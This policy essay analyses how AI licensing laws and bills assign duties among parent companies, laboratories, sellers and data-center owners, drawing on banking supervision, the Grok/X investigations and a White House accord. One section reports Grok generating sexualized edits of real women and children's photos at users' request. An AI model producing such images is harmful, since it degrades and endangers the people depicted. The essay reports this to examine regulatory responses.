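- If a consortium has a model built and puts it on the market, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, though the Commission would decide case by case.
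- If a company modifies someone else's model, it becomes the provider of the modified version when the changes take more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.
- If a developer uploads its model to another company's online repository, the developer remains the provider.

In the Larch group, the EU would probably regulate Larch Models, which has its sister company develop the model and sells it under its own name. California would regulate Larch Research. If the group sold the same model in both places, two of its companies would be responsible, but not Larch Holdings, whose board approved the training run.

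The European definition works well for customers, who can see whose name is on the product, but less well for a license to train, because a company that trains a model and never sells it is not clearly a provider. The Act partly addresses this by requiring a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the 10^25 threshold. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. This gives officials a contact, but the representative need not have any power over the model.

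### The bills in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, follows California in regulating the trainer. It defines a frontier developer as an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model or started to. It also sets two higher tiers, measured over the previous 36 months with affiliates included. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

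The July bill regulates every company that trains a frontier model and uses a company's finances only to decide how strictly. This improves on the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, which, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue. Under that draft, a laboratory that was funded by its parent and sold nothing might have escaped regulation.

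Counting AI spending also helps separate large AI groups from small ones whose revenue comes from elsewhere. In a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, a supporter argued that tying coverage to large investments in AI research would spare smaller companies. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan had proposed a related trigger in 2025, based on a company's total research spending instead of the size of any one model.

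The July bill's definition of "affiliate," however, may leave out a parent that owns its laboratory's shares directly. Read literally, the definition requires an affiliate to control another entity, or be controlled by one, "through an intermediary," and a direct owner has no intermediary. California's definition covers both direct and indirect control. The omission looks like a drafting error. The bill also refers to its numbered definitions by letter, which suggests that its drafters had not finished checking it. But a company facing an expensive audit would have a reason to argue for the literal reading in court.

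Under the July version, a large developer must publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for an annual audit. A very large developer must also hire an independent verification organization, a private evaluator with a government license, to assess it continually. A parent company that has trained no models has none of these duties.

The emergency power also applies only to frontier developers. The commerce secretary could suspend a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Larch Research would have to obey such an order, but Larch Models is not a frontier developer, so an order for it to stop selling the model would have no clear basis. The bill would also make this power the only way for any federal official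 to restrict a model on those grounds.

Trahan has since revised the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays Politico's report that the new version would let stricter state laws stand and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on. Trahan published a summary on November 19 but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July wording is therefore the best guide to the definitions, and the revision is a chance to correct them.

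Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a license, since a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe its independent evaluators and its regulator in the Commerce Department, but they do not discuss affiliates or mention any duty for a parent. For a group like Larch, much would depend on whether the final statute forbids only a *developer* or *anyone* to release an unapproved model. If it covers only developers, Larch Models could argue that it had developed nothing. A rule that covers anyone would bind Larch Models without any definition of control, which is one advantage of licensing an activity over Jayapal's approach of chartering a company for its whole business.

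Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. As with MONITOR, Hashim and colleagues describe duties for AI companies but none for their parent organizations.

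SAFE would also let the government's AI testing center, CAISI, limit how fast a model's capabilities grow or how much a company puts into developing it. California may try something similar. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations from Governor Gavin Newsom that include a cap on the computing power a company may use to have AI systems do AI research. Such limits work poorly if only the trainer is licensed. If the cap applies to Larch Research but not to a sister company, the group can do the rest of the research there. A regulator would have to count the whole group's computing power, and so would need the right to see all of the group's records.

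Other proposals place the duty in slightly different places:

- The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more, and release would generally depend on carrying out its recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.
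- The AI Kill Switch Act looks at the seller's income. It would cover a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if an operator offering it to others had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast. At Larch, the company with that income would be Larch Models.
- Anthropic circulated a draft bill of its own, which Politico published in October. It would make developers test their models and accept independent evaluation.

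Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Anthropic draft would be much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not halt a model on its own authority and would have to ask a judge, according to Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, which cites Reuters.

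For corporate groups, that slower procedure might have one advantage. A federal court's injunction binds the party it is addressed to and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with that party. If a judge ordered Larch Research to stop supplying a model, Larch Holdings and Larch Models could not knowingly help it evade the order. An agency's order under the FRONTIER Act would bind others in this way only if Congress wrote that into the statute.

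The laws and the bill with the clearest definitions compare as follows.

| Law or bill | Company with the duties | Role of affiliates | Duty on a parent that trains nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The person that trained the model or began to | Their revenue counts toward the $500 million line | None |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Closely follows California | Closely follows California | None, but a large developer must report its ownership |
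| Illinois SB 315 | Closely follows California | Closely follows California | None, but a large developer must report its ownership |
| EU AI Act | The provider, which develops or commissions the model and markets it under its own name | None in the definition of a provider | None, unless the parent is itself the provider |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The entity that trained the model or began to | Their revenue and AI spending count over 36 months | None |

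### A small laboratory in a large group

Suppose a laboratory called Rowan AI has $200 million a year in revenue and has trained one frontier model. Its parent, Rowan Group, takes in $90 billion a year, mostly from outside AI.

Rowan AI's own revenue is below California's $500 million threshold, but the parent's revenue also counts and puts it far above. Rowan AI is therefore a large frontier developer and must publish a safety framework and follow it. The maximum penalty for each violation of the framework is $1 million. Rowan AI earns that much in a little under two days and Rowan Group in about six minutes, but California can collect only from Rowan AI.

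The FRONTIER Act would make a bigger difference. Suppose that over three years Rowan AI had $500 million in revenue and spent $900 million on AI development, while Rowan Group paid another $12 billion for the computing power its laboratory used in training. Rowan AI's own spending is below $1 billion, so by itself it would not be a large developer. With its parent's money included, it is a very large developer and must hire an independent verification organization. But if Rowan Group owns the shares directly and a court accepts the literal reading of "affiliate," Rowan AI falls to the lowest tier, where it would have to publish reports on new models and disclose incidents but would not need an audit or a safety framework.

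Penalties under the July bill could reach $1 million per violation per day, and $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. Rowan AI takes in about $550,000 a day and Rowan Group takes in almost $250 million a day, but limited liability would protect Rowan Group as it protects Larch Holdings.

European law leaves the maximum fine unclear. The AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of "their" worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit would be €15 million if only Rowan AI's turnover counts, since 3% of it is $6 million, but $2.7 billion if Rowan Group's counts. For its other fines, the Act uses the term "undertaking," which in EU competition cases can mean a parent together with the subsidiaries it effectively directs. A company would surely point out that the article on general-purpose models does not use that term.

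Counting a parent's revenue is a sensible way to measure what a laboratory can afford, since Rowan Group is rich enough to pay for any safety work Rowan AI needs. But American legislators have assumed that the parent's money is available to the laboratory without requiring the parent to provide it. If Rowan Group cut the laboratory's safety budget in half, it would break none of these laws, and Rowan AI would still have to keep its published promises with what was left.

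### Grok and X

Regulators' response to Grok partly tests the trainer approach, because one company developed the model while another ran the social network where it caused the most visible harm. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, to make them look undressed or nearly so. Grok posted the results in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days.

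Some authorities already had questions about the data xAI used to train Grok, and many more opened inquiries over the images. The authorities directed their inquiries at different companies.

| Date | Authority | Company it named | Why that company |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Irish Data Protection Commission | X Internet Unlimited Company, X's Irish subsidiary | It handled Europeans' posts, which went into training Grok |
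| January 12, 2026 | Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | X | It ran a service on which users share content |
| January 14, 2026 | California's attorney general | xAI | It developed and offered the tool that made the images |
| January 26, 2026 | European Commission | X | It ran a very large platform and had added Grok to it |
| February 3, 2026 | UK Information Commissioner's Office | X Internet Unlimited Company and X.AI LLC | Each was responsible for handling personal data |
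| February 17, 2026 | Irish Data Protection Commission | X Internet Unlimited Company | It handled the data of Europeans who appeared in the images |

Four of the six actions named only X, but this does not mean that officials blamed X more than xAI. The European Commission was applying the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the Irish authority was applying privacy law to the company responsible for X's European users. Neither was applying a law about training frontier models. SB 53 would have led California to xAI, but its threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The attorney general relied on other laws.

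Ofcom's response to Grok shows what can happen when no law specifically covers the developer. In February 2026, Ofcom said it could not investigate illegal images created by the stand-alone Grok service, because the UK's Online Safety Act does not cover every chatbot. It could pursue X, where users shared the images, but xAI offered the same kind of tool through its own app. Ofcom said it was still considering whether xAI had broken a separate rule on age checks for pornography.

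The attempts to fix the problem are another reason to name the developer. On January 9, X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images in replies, but people could still make images in xAI's separate Grok app, which X had no way to switch off. If X was using the model on xAI's systems rather than running its own copy, xAI could have changed the model's behavior in both places, so an order to xAI would have covered more than an order to X.

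Licensing xAI alone would still have missed part of what went wrong. Somebody decided to let Grok publish edited photographs of strangers directly beneath their posts, where the images would spread fastest. That was a decision about a social network, and pre-release tests of the model might not have covered it. A license could require xAI to check how its distributors intend to use a model, as a drug manufacturer must monitor what happens after its medicine reaches patients. But X and xAI shared an owner, and a laboratory is unlikely to refuse its model to a company its owner also controls.

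Naming the operating companies had a practical benefit. SpaceX took over xAI the day before the Information Commissioner's Office announced its investigations. Because the office had named X.AI LLC and X's Irish subsidiary, the takeover did not change whom it was investigating. None of the six actions named SpaceX or Musk.

The European Commission had gone further in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for breaches unrelated to Grok, including the misleading use of blue checkmarks. Musk complained that it had imposed the fine on him personally as well as on X.

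## Supervising the parent as well, on the banking model

Licensing only the company that trains a model would leave its parent unsupervised, just as the Grok inquiries left out SpaceX. In American banking, by contrast, a company that controls a bank must get approval from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, open its books to the Fed's examiners and follow the Fed's orders, even if it has never taken a deposit itself.

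An AI law that followed the banking model would still license the company that trains the AI. The parent would need its own approval and would owe duties directly to the government.

### The case for reaching above the trainer

The board of Larch Holdings could start a training run early because it chose the directors of Larch Research. A parent can also set its laboratory's budget, fix the launch date and decide how much to spend on protecting the weights.

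At Alphabet, the parent's chief executive can make such choices. In August 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced new leadership for Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Google and its parent. According to the memo in Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*, he put Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, in charge of the laboratory and of Gemini's development, reporting to him. Demis Hassabis, who had run the laboratory, became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He said that handing over was his own decision.

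Pichai also has to divide scarce computing capacity between DeepMind and Google's other businesses. Google Cloud could sell more to customers if DeepMind used less. In October he said the cloud business was giving up short-term revenue because of "compute trade-offs to support frontier AI development," according to Kantrowitz's *Sundar Pichai*. That choice favored DeepMind, but whoever can give it more capacity for training can also decide how much it gets for safety tests, and a regulator that supervised only DeepMind's British company would not see that decision.

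Launch dates matter to a parent's investors. *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Google had planned to release its flagship Gemini model in June but missed the date. Alphabet's shares closed about 4% lower on the day of the leadership changes, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside Google's AI reset*. The delay may have contributed to the fall, but several well-known researchers were also leaving. Pichai told Kantrowitz that the model, Gemini 4 Argon, needed more time than earlier ones because of its capabilities. A group with less money or a more impatient owner might have released it in June.

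Security spending is the least visible of these decisions. Companies in a group usually share networks, buildings and login systems, which the parent or a sister company may buy and run. If Larch Holdings runs the shared network carelessly, the engineers at Larch Research cannot fully protect the weights, however good their own practices are.

Opponents of group supervision can argue that the threat of losing the laboratory's license already restrains the parent, but that threat works mostly after something has gone wrong, and only if the regulator finds out.

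### How American law supervises a bank's owner

A bank gets its charter, its license to operate, from a state or from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency. The charter names only the bank. The bank's own regulator examines it and can close it if it fails.

Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, a company needs the Fed's approval before it acquires control of a bank. Buying 25% of a class of voting shares gives it control, and a smaller stake sometimes does too. The Fed considers the applicant's finances, its managers and the likely effect on competition and local communities. It must refuse an applicant that fails to give adequate assurance that it will supply the information the Fed needs about the company and its affiliates. An approved company then registers as a bank holding company.

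The Federal Reserve's *Consolidated Supervision of Bank Holding Companies and the Combined U.S. Operations* (2008), a letter to examiners and large banks last revised in January 2026, explains why the Fed supervises a bank's parent as well. Financial trouble can spread quickly from one company in a group to another, and large groups run their businesses with little regard to which company each belongs to. An examiner who sees only one subsidiary will miss risks that pass between companies.

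**Inspection.** The Fed can inspect the parent and its subsidiaries, and demand reports from them, on their finances, systems for controlling risk and compliance with the law. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance for the Consolidated Supervision of Domestic Bank Holding Companies*, attached to the letter that covers the largest groups, lists what examiners have to understand, including strategy, new lines of business, budgets, how the group divides its capital, and how far the bank and its affiliates depend on one another.

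Examiners also judge the parent's board. They expect it to choose competent managers, give them incentives to run the group safely, set limits on risk and maintain an independent internal audit. At least every three years, the Fed tests whether that audit works.

The Fed can order a parent or a nonbank subsidiary to stop an unsafe practice or a violation of law, even when the practice has no direct connection with the bank. It can also require the parent to close or sell a nonbank business that seriously endangers the bank.

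The January 2026 revision removed every reference to reputational risk, which narrowed what examiners look for. Critics had complained that the idea was so vague that examiners could use it to push banks into dropping lawful customers. An AI regulator with power over parents would face the same complaint, and legislators could prevent some of it by listing in the statute the harms that justify an order.

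A bank's parent must act as a "source of strength", able to support the bank with money when the bank is in trouble. The Fed put this duty into a regulation in 1984, but its legal basis was uncertain. In the late 1980s the Fed tried to make MCorp, a Texas holding company, use its assets to support its failing banks. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that the Fed had no power to do this. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling a year later on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the Fed had that power. Congress wrote the duty into statute in 2010, as an exception to the limited liability that normally protects a parent.

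The 2010 statute does not specify how much a parent has to pay. An older rule does, but only when a bank's capital falls too low. The bank then has to submit a plan to restore its capital, and regulators can accept the plan only if the parent guarantees it. The guarantee is limited to 5% of the bank's total assets or the amount the bank needs, whichever is smaller. The parent of a bank with $20 billion in assets would risk at most $1 billion.

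**Dealings with affiliates.** Sections 23A and 23B of the Federal Reserve Act stop a group from using its bank as a source of cheap money. Section 23A limits "covered transactions", such as loans from the bank to an affiliate, guarantees of an affiliate's debts and purchases of its assets, to 10% of the bank's capital for any one affiliate and 20% for all affiliates together. A bank with $10 billion in capital could lend at most $1 billion to its parent's leasing company and $2 billion to all its affiliates together. The affiliate must also put up collateral for a loan, and the required amount rises to 130% of the loan for risky collateral such as shares. The bank generally may not buy bad loans from an affiliate.

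Section 23B also requires a bank's dealings with its affiliates to be on terms at least as good for the bank as it would get from an unrelated company. The rule covers services as well as loans, so a parent cannot take money out of its bank by overcharging it for computers or office space.

**Umbrella supervision.** The Fed oversees the group as a whole, but other regulators still supervise individual subsidiaries. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the stockbroker, state insurance commissioners supervise the insurer, and the bank's own regulator examines the bank. The Federal Reserve letter tells examiners to rely on these regulators' reports "to the fullest extent possible" and to concentrate on whatever no other regulator supervises or whatever involves more than one company in the group. Under the Fed's guidance, if it wants a special report from the stockbroker, it should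 first ask the stockbroker's own regulator to get it. Congress relaxed some of the limits on examining such subsidiaries in 2010, but the guidance still describes the older procedure.

### Two European devices

Article 21a of the European Union's Capital Requirements Directive, added in 2019, also requires certain holding companies to get approval. An applicant must show that it can coordinate its subsidiaries, handle conflicts between them and enforce its policies across the group. The group's structure must not obstruct supervision, and the holding company's managers and main shareholders must be suitable. If a holding company later falls short, supervisors can let the bank it owns keep operating but suspend the holding company's votes in it, or tell the holding company to transfer its shares in the bank to its own shareholders.

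Article 21a also has an exemption that American law lacks in this form. A holding company needs no approval if it exists mainly to hold shares, makes no management, operational or financial decisions that affect the group, and leaves a subsidiary bank with the means and legal authority to make the whole group comply. A parent can therefore avoid supervision by actually giving up control of the decisions supervisors care about.

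The other European device applies when a bank first asks for its license. If the bank has "close links" with other people or companies, the authorities must refuse the license if those links, or a foreign law that governs one of those companies, would prevent effective supervision. EU lawmakers adopted the rule in 1995, after the collapse of BCCI, a bank whose structure had kept its supervisors from overseeing it effectively.

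Close links include control, as well as ownership of 20% or more of a company's votes or capital. Microsoft probably still owned more than 20% of OpenAI after OpenAI's share sale of March 2026, so the two would have close links even though Microsoft does not control OpenAI. Amazon's projected stake in Anthropic is below 20% but would pass that level if Amazon converted all its notes. Close links would not automatically block a license. OpenAI would have to show that its link to Microsoft did not prevent the regulator from seeing or stopping what it needed to, for instance by producing the contract that gives Microsoft access to OpenAI's models.

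### What the rules would look like at Alphabet

A licensing law could apply each of these devices to Alphabet, though some need more change than others.

| Device | In banking | At Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| License | The bank holds the charter | Google LLC holds the license, with DeepMind Technologies Limited named on it or licensed separately |
| Approval of the owner | The Fed approves and registers any company that controls a bank | Alphabet Inc. and XXVI Holdings Inc., the company between Alphabet and Google, apply and register |
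| Inspection | The Fed reads the parent's budgets and strategy | The regulator reads Alphabet's papers on computing, security, launch dates and DeepMind's leadership |
| Orders | The Fed can tell the parent to stop an unsafe practice | The regulator can tell Alphabet not to overrule a safety decision at Google |
| Source of strength | The parent supports a troubled bank | Alphabet pays for testing, security, accidents and unpaid fines, up to a set limit |
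| Sections 23A and 23B | Limits on loans, and market terms | Approval before weights move to another company, and a reserve of computing for safety work |
| Umbrella supervision | Other regulators keep their own subsidiaries | California keeps its permits for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company |
| EU exemption | A passive holding company needs no approval | Alphabet escapes approval if it leaves these decisions to Google |
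| Close links | No license if the links prevent supervision | No license if a partner or a foreign law keeps records out of reach |

**Who registers.** The two companies above Google LLC are easy to find, but it is harder to decide what to do about Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who control Alphabet through their votes. The Bank Holding Company Act applies to companies, and a separate law requires individuals to notify regulators before they take control of a bank. Brin is more than a shareholder, since he worked to motivate Google's staff before the August changes, according to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026). A rule that registered only companies would not cover him or Elon Musk at SpaceX, but the European test of whether main shareholders are suitable would cover both.

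An American regulator could demand records from Alphabet, but would need British cooperation to inspect the London offices of DeepMind's British company. Bank supervisors handle the same problem with foreign branches through agreements to share information.

The Fed's list of what to inspect, which covers budgets, strategy and dependencies, would also work well for an AI regulator. At Alphabet, examiners would want to see how much computing DeepMind asked for and received, what the security team asked for, and who approved Argon's release and on what evidence. They would not need the code that places advertisements. The bill from Sanders and Casar would go much further and give a new department complete access to AI laboratories' digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI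 Models*).

Giving examiners complete access would cause a problem at Google Cloud, because Anthropic, a competitor, trains and runs Claude on Google's machines. An examiner checking on Gemini could obtain Anthropic's secrets. The statute would need to specify which records the examiner may take and forbid passing them on to Google.

**Computing power.** Section 23B's requirement of market terms would help in a group such as Larch, where the parent could charge its laboratory so much for computers that the laboratory had no money left to pay a fine. But Alphabet's laboratory lacks chips more than money. Pichai told Kantrowitz that AI companies need to dedicate enough computing to make sure they can deploy models safely. A license could require them to do so.

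Suppose the condition required setting aside computing for safety tests equal to 5% of what went into the model. For a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations, the reserve would be 1.5 × 10^25. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about 35 days for the training and 42 hours for the tests. Google Cloud could not sell those 42 hours to anyone else. Tests also take staff and calendar time, so the regulator would need to set a minimum testing period.

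The percentage limits in section 23A make sense for money because a loan of 5% of a bank's capital is half as dangerous as one of 10%. Half a copy of a model's weights is useless, but one whole copy is enough to run the model, so an AI rule would have to allow or forbid each transfer. It could let Waymo or Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, use Gemini through an ordinary online connection, which Google can cut off, but require a security check before either received a copy of the weights.

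Sections 23A and 23B protect the bank from its affiliates, whereas rules on weights would mainly protect outsiders, who could be harmed if a dangerous model left the one company that the government had examined.

**Staff.** Hassabis chairs DeepMind, is Alphabet's chief scientist and runs Isomorphic Labs. Nothing is wrong with this, but a license condition that depends on "the responsible officer" must specify which job that person is acting in. The officer with power to stop a training run should work for the licensee, and Alphabet should have to tell the regulator before replacing that officer. American banks in financial trouble already have to notify regulators before they appoint a new director or senior executive.

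Rules on affiliates will not cover some staff moves. Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left in August to start Discovery Loop, an independent company that will automate machine-learning research. He took at least three prominent colleagues with him, and Google is an investor in the company and its cloud supplier, according to The Straits Times. Unless Google controls Discovery Loop, the company is not an affiliate, and none of Alphabet's duties would cover it. Discovery Loop would need a license only if it trained a frontier model itself.

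Alphabet can easily afford to be a source of strength for its laboratory, and has supported it before. A duty to provide that support would matter more at a company such as Rowan Group, which could halve its laboratory's safety budget without breaking any state law. If Rowan AI's license required $60 million a year in security and testing and the laboratory could spare only $30 million, the parent would have to supply the other $30 million. Legislators could cap the parent's liability, as they did for bank capital plans, to keep investors from treating a stake in an AI laboratory as an unlimited debt.

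A bank's parent has to help the bank survive, but an AI regulator may want the laboratory to stop work altogether. The law would therefore also have to make the parent pay for a safe shutdown, including guarding the stored weights once the laboratory has no income.

### How much of Alphabet to draw in

A direct copy of the Bank Holding Company Act would put all of Alphabet under the AI regulator, including Search, YouTube, Android and Waymo. The Fed seldom has to supervise such unrelated businesses, because the Act generally confines bank holding companies to banking and closely related business, or to finance more broadly if they meet extra conditions. Alphabet, by contrast, makes most of its profit from advertising, which an AI safety agency has no particular ability to judge.

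The Fed examines nonbank subsidiaries mainly to find out whether they could harm the bank or weaken the parent's ability to support it. An AI regulator could limit its work in the same way, ignoring Waymo until Waymo held a copy of the weights, trained a large model or shared a vulnerable network with DeepMind.

That would reduce the cost but leave the strongest objection to full supervision, which is political. An agency that can inspect Alphabet and SpaceX and give them orders has some hold over YouTube and X. A government could use a dispute about AI security to obtain concessions about what people post there. The complaints about reputational risk at banks show that this kind of pressure has precedent.

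In return for supervision, banks also get deposit insurance from the government and emergency loans from the Fed, so taxpayers have a direct interest in how the banks' parent companies behave. Frontier developers have no such insurance. Supporters of group supervision can answer that the public still bears the losses from a serious accident, with no fund to cover them, but this is a better argument for rules about accidents than for oversight of a parent's whole business.

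A narrower law could leave most of Alphabet alone in one of several ways.

*Duties for named decisions.* Alphabet would register, but would owe duties only when making decisions about training runs, the laboratory's computing, security, releases and the appointment of the responsible officer. The regulator could demand papers on those subjects from any company in the group. The duties would not cover decisions that affect safety by accident. If Alphabet told every business to cut its staff by a tenth, the security team would shrink even though the order was not about AI. A source-of-strength duty would close part of that gap, because Alphabet would still have to pay for the security that the license required.

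*An intermediate holding company.* Since 2016 the Fed has required foreign banks with at least $50 billion in American assets, not counting their branches, to put their American subsidiaries under one US holding company, which the Fed supervises. Congress could make Alphabet put its frontier AI work into a similar company. Search and YouTube would then stay outside the regulator's supervision, but so would Alphabet's board, unless it kept some duties. Google Cloud would be hard to place. If it stayed outside, it could take computers from the laboratory without the regulator's knowledge, and if Alphabet put it inside, the regulator would also be supervising a general cloud business. The move would be expensive, since Google LLC currently does much of the AI work and also runs Search.

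*Exemption for a passive parent.* Under the European rule, Alphabet would need no approval if it left the important decisions to Google LLC. Its lawyers could argue that it already does, because Pichai is also Google's chief executive and may have acted in that role when he chose DeepMind's new head. The regulator would have to read Alphabet's board minutes to check. If the board approves large training budgets or release dates, Alphabet should not get the exemption.

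Duties for named decisions look like the best choice for Alphabet, which has ample money and a license holder that does nearly all the work. SpaceX may need closer supervision of the whole group's finances. Its AI business runs at a loss, so xAI's safety budget depends on how well the rest of SpaceX is doing.

### The White House accord and the boards it relies on

Some companies have already accepted in writing that their boards should oversee frontier AI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk to sign White House Super Intelligence*, companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and misbehavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee all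 this. The accord is voluntary and added no regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Hindustan Times lists the signatories in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord refers to a company's board of directors but does not specify which company in a group, so the third column below is inferred from each group's structure.

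| Group | Who signed | Board that would set up the committee | Who chooses that board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Sundar Pichai | Alphabet Inc. | Shareholders, with Page and Brin holding just over half the votes |
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman, its president | OpenAI Group PBC, or the OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation appoints the PBC's directors |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Anthropic, PBC | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority |
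| xAI | Elon Musk | SpaceX | Musk, through his votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Meta Platforms, Inc. | Zuckerberg, through his votes |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | NVIDIA Corporation | Shareholders |

Pichai signed the accord for Google, but Google LLC is a wholly owned subsidiary. The directors who are independent of management sit on Alphabet's board, so a useful committee would have to be there. Following the accord would therefore involve Google's parent, as banking law would. At OpenAI, the committee could belong to either of two boards. A committee of the nonprofit can already stop a release, and if the PBC created another, the two could disagree about the same model.

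Musk signed as the head of xAI. By December 3, when officials met the companies to discuss progress, the White House listed SpaceX instead, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). SpaceX's board is the natural place for the committee now, but Musk has enough votes to remove any director who serves on it. Zuckerberg has the same power at Meta. A director may count as "independent" just by having no job at the company, which does little to protect one who opposes the controlling shareholder.

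At the December meeting, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim to" have the board committees meet by then. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the September signing but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times. The accord therefore does not commit Microsoft to creating a committee, either for the models it trains or for those it resells.

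## Separating models from infrastructure

Supervising Larch Holdings as well as its laboratory would still leave out Tarn Cloud, which owns the computers but is not owned by any Larch company. Legislators could cover Tarn by assigning duties to each function, whichever company performs it. Under layered licensing, the company that runs the data center holds one license and the company that trains the model holds another. Structural separation goes further by forbidding one group from owning both the data centers and the models.

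### A license for each layer

In May 2023, Microsoft published a blueprint called *Governing AI* that divides AI technology into five layers: applications, the online connections through which applications reach a model, the trained models, software that speeds up training, and data centers. Microsoft argued that each company's legal duties should depend on which layers it manages. Under its proposal, a developer would need a license for a highly capable model, and the operator of the data center that ran it would need a license covering cybersecurity, physical security and safety design.

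The blueprint proposes licensing the operator separately because of AI systems that control power grids or water supplies. The developer of such a system would build in a "safety brake", a way for people to switch it off. The licensed data center would provide a second one, so that its operators could step in if the software failed. A water company could build its own data center and apply for the license instead of renting from a cloud company.

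The model developer and the infrastructure owner can also be different companies during training. OpenAI's staff in San Francisco developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for them near Des Moines, Iowa, with more than 10,000 advanced chips when it opened. A license held by OpenAI could have governed its engineers' work in California, but Microsoft owned the buildings and machines in Iowa.

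Smith's three-stage scheme would require OpenAI to train only in an approved Microsoft data center. Smith also describes a lighter alternative, in which the government would license only the release of a model and refuse if the developer had trained it insecurely. The cloud company would then not need to apply, but the refusal would come too late if a thief had already copied the weights.

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616), a U.S. Senate bill from Mitt Romney and four other senators, would have put duties on several layers of the AI industry without using licenses. A new office in the Commerce Department would have overseen those duties.

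- The owner of a very large data center would report its location and the owner's name.
- Sellers of advanced chips and cloud providers would check their foreign customers, including who ultimately owned them and where they would use the product.
- A frontier developer would test its model for certain dangers during training and protect the weights to a federal standard.
- Anyone seeking to release a frontier model would test it and send the office the results. The office could then take 90 days to review the model and could forbid the release.

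The office could have blocked a model only over chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Fines would have run up to $1 million a day, and anyone who knowingly released a forbidden model would have faced up to ten years in prison. But nobody would have needed permission to build a data center, sell chips or begin training.

The bill's definition of "deploy" covers only a *developer's* act of giving access to a model outside its own custody, which would have caused trouble in a group such as Larch. If Larch Research passed a new model to Larch Models without notifying the office, Larch Research would have broken the law. But Larch Models, which trained nothing, could argue that its own sales were not deployment, even though the ban applies to any "person".

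The bill's data center threshold would also have missed some capable sites. It was 10^20 operations a second, about the speed of a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips. A cluster half that size can train a frontier model in 23 days, but its owner would not have had to report it. The bill lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

California's SB 1047 demanded more of companies that run large computing clusters than S.5616, which required checks only on foreign customers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the June version, lists the operator's duties whenever any customer, foreign or domestic, used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator had to identify the customer and its business purpose, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, keep records of the customer's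 access for seven years, and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using.

The developer also had to be able to halt its own training, so two companies could have stopped the same run. The list did not specify when the operator should act on its own judgment. Operators had to publish their prices and not discriminate unlawfully among customers, which would matter at a company such as SpaceX, whose tenant Anthropic competes with SpaceX's own laboratory.

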